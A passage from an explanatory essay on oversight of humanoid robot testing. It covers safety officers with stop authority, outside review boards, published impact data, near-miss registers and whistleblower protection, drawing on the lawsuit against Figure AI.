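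These objections are much stronger against fixed limits and frequent outside approvals than against a duty to measure the robot's strength, tell the testers the results and record what went wrong. A crew can do all of that without knowing the right limit in advance, and a careful crew already does most of this work. Some builders may still object to the paperwork, but a few pages for each stage is a small burden when the robot can break bones.

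### Giving a safety officer the power to stop tests

A safety officer can act faster than any outsider because they see the robot every day. Gruendel's allegations suggest what can go wrong if the officer can only advise. DDG reports that Gruendel alleges in the complaint that Figure removed the safety feature without approval from the people responsible for safety. An officer with real authority could have kept the robot switched off until someone replaced the feature or showed that it wasn't needed.

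The officer needs to be able to stop a test without asking the chief engineer, whose schedule the stop will delay. To keep a mistaken stop from lasting weeks, the company can name one senior person who may overrule the officer in writing. The robot should stay off until that person decides, and the testers should see the reasons.

NASA used a similar arrangement for its Valkyrie humanoid, with more senior managers approving higher risks. That works poorly if the most senior person is also the one who most wants to speed up testing. The officer should therefore report to the company's board of directors, and the chief executive shouldn't be able to dismiss the officer without the board's approval. Even then, a company that wants to sell robots pays the officer's salary, and directors who have invested in it may want the same.

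### Review by an outside board

An outside board doesn't depend on the project's success. Universities already use ethics boards to approve research on people, and US rules let these boards suspend federally funded studies. This oversight would normally protect a volunteer who is struck by a robot arm in a pain study. It usually wouldn't cover a technician who holds a prototype's tether, even though the technician may face greater danger, because the technician is an employee doing a job and not a research subject.

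The board could review only the first test with people rather than every step. If that review takes five working days, it adds a week instead of seven months. The board can also set conditions in advance for later changes, such as a maximum contact force and a minimum number of clean trials, and let the safety officer check them. Only a change that doesn't meet those conditions would go back to the board.

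A board that relies on the builder's figures may repeat the builder's mistakes, so it should be able to order its own bench test and choose the poses in which the robot pushes against a sensor. Its members also need to understand robots, and in a young industry many people who do will work for competitors. A confidentiality agreement can protect the builder's designs, but a member whose employer would gain from a delay should not vote.

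### Publishing impact data

If Figure had published its impact tests, outsiders could check Gruendel's claim that the force was more than twice what fractures a skull. They would need to know the peak force, the speed, the robot's pose, the contact area, the stiffness of the target, whether the target could move, and which controller the robot was running. A single score, such as 1X's Head Injury Criterion figure for NEO, is much less useful.

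Makers have some reason to keep these results private, since a competitor could use them to estimate an actuator's performance, though the force of a blow reveals little about how to build the motor. A more serious problem is that each company could choose the test that makes its robot look best, such as a blow to a padded head that is free to move. An agreed set of tests, including ones for a trapped hand and a trapped head, would make robots easier to compare.

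Publishing data can't prevent a dangerous test, because the crew has to take the measurements first. The data are more useful to people deciding whether to work near the robot, to insurers, and to other builders who would otherwise have to discover the same hazards themselves.

### Reporting near misses and protecting the people who report them

US employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within a day. These rules don't require them to report that a robot punched a refrigerator and missed the person beside it. Yet the event may reveal the same fault as a serious injury would, before anyone gets hurt.

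A shared register would help because each laboratory sees only a few such events. If 20 companies each had one unexplained kick a year after loading a new controller, each might dismiss it as a freak occurrence. If they pooled their reports, they would have 20 cases a year and a much better chance of finding the cause. The register could follow the model used in US aviation, where NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the regulator and pilots who report their own mistakes receive some protection from penalties.

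News reports are a poor substitute. OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025) is an entry on the Figure case in a public monitor of AI incidents, but it is machine-written and describes a lawsuit, not an investigated accident. The public learned of the refrigerator only because a dismissed employee went to court. Even injuries can remain unknown to the public for years. In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported workplace injuries at the rocket company SpaceX, including crushed limbs and amputations, according to CNA's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*.

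A register depends on employees who are willing to report. Gruendel set up an anonymous survey for injuries and near misses at Figure, but according to the complaint, some employees preferred to tell him in person. A company needs both routes because anonymous reports protect the employee, but an investigator who can't ask which controller was running may be unable to find the fault.

Legal protection usually helps only after the employer has retaliated. Devin Kim, an engineer and another former safety advocate, sued xAI in California in June 2026, CNA reports. He says the company dismissed him nine months earlier, in September 2025. His claims are also allegations, and the case concerns a chatbot rather than a robot, but it follows a similar course. In nine months, a robot company could run hundreds more tests, and damages awarded later can't undo an injury from one of them. An employee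 who sees an immediate danger therefore needs someone who can stop the robot that day.
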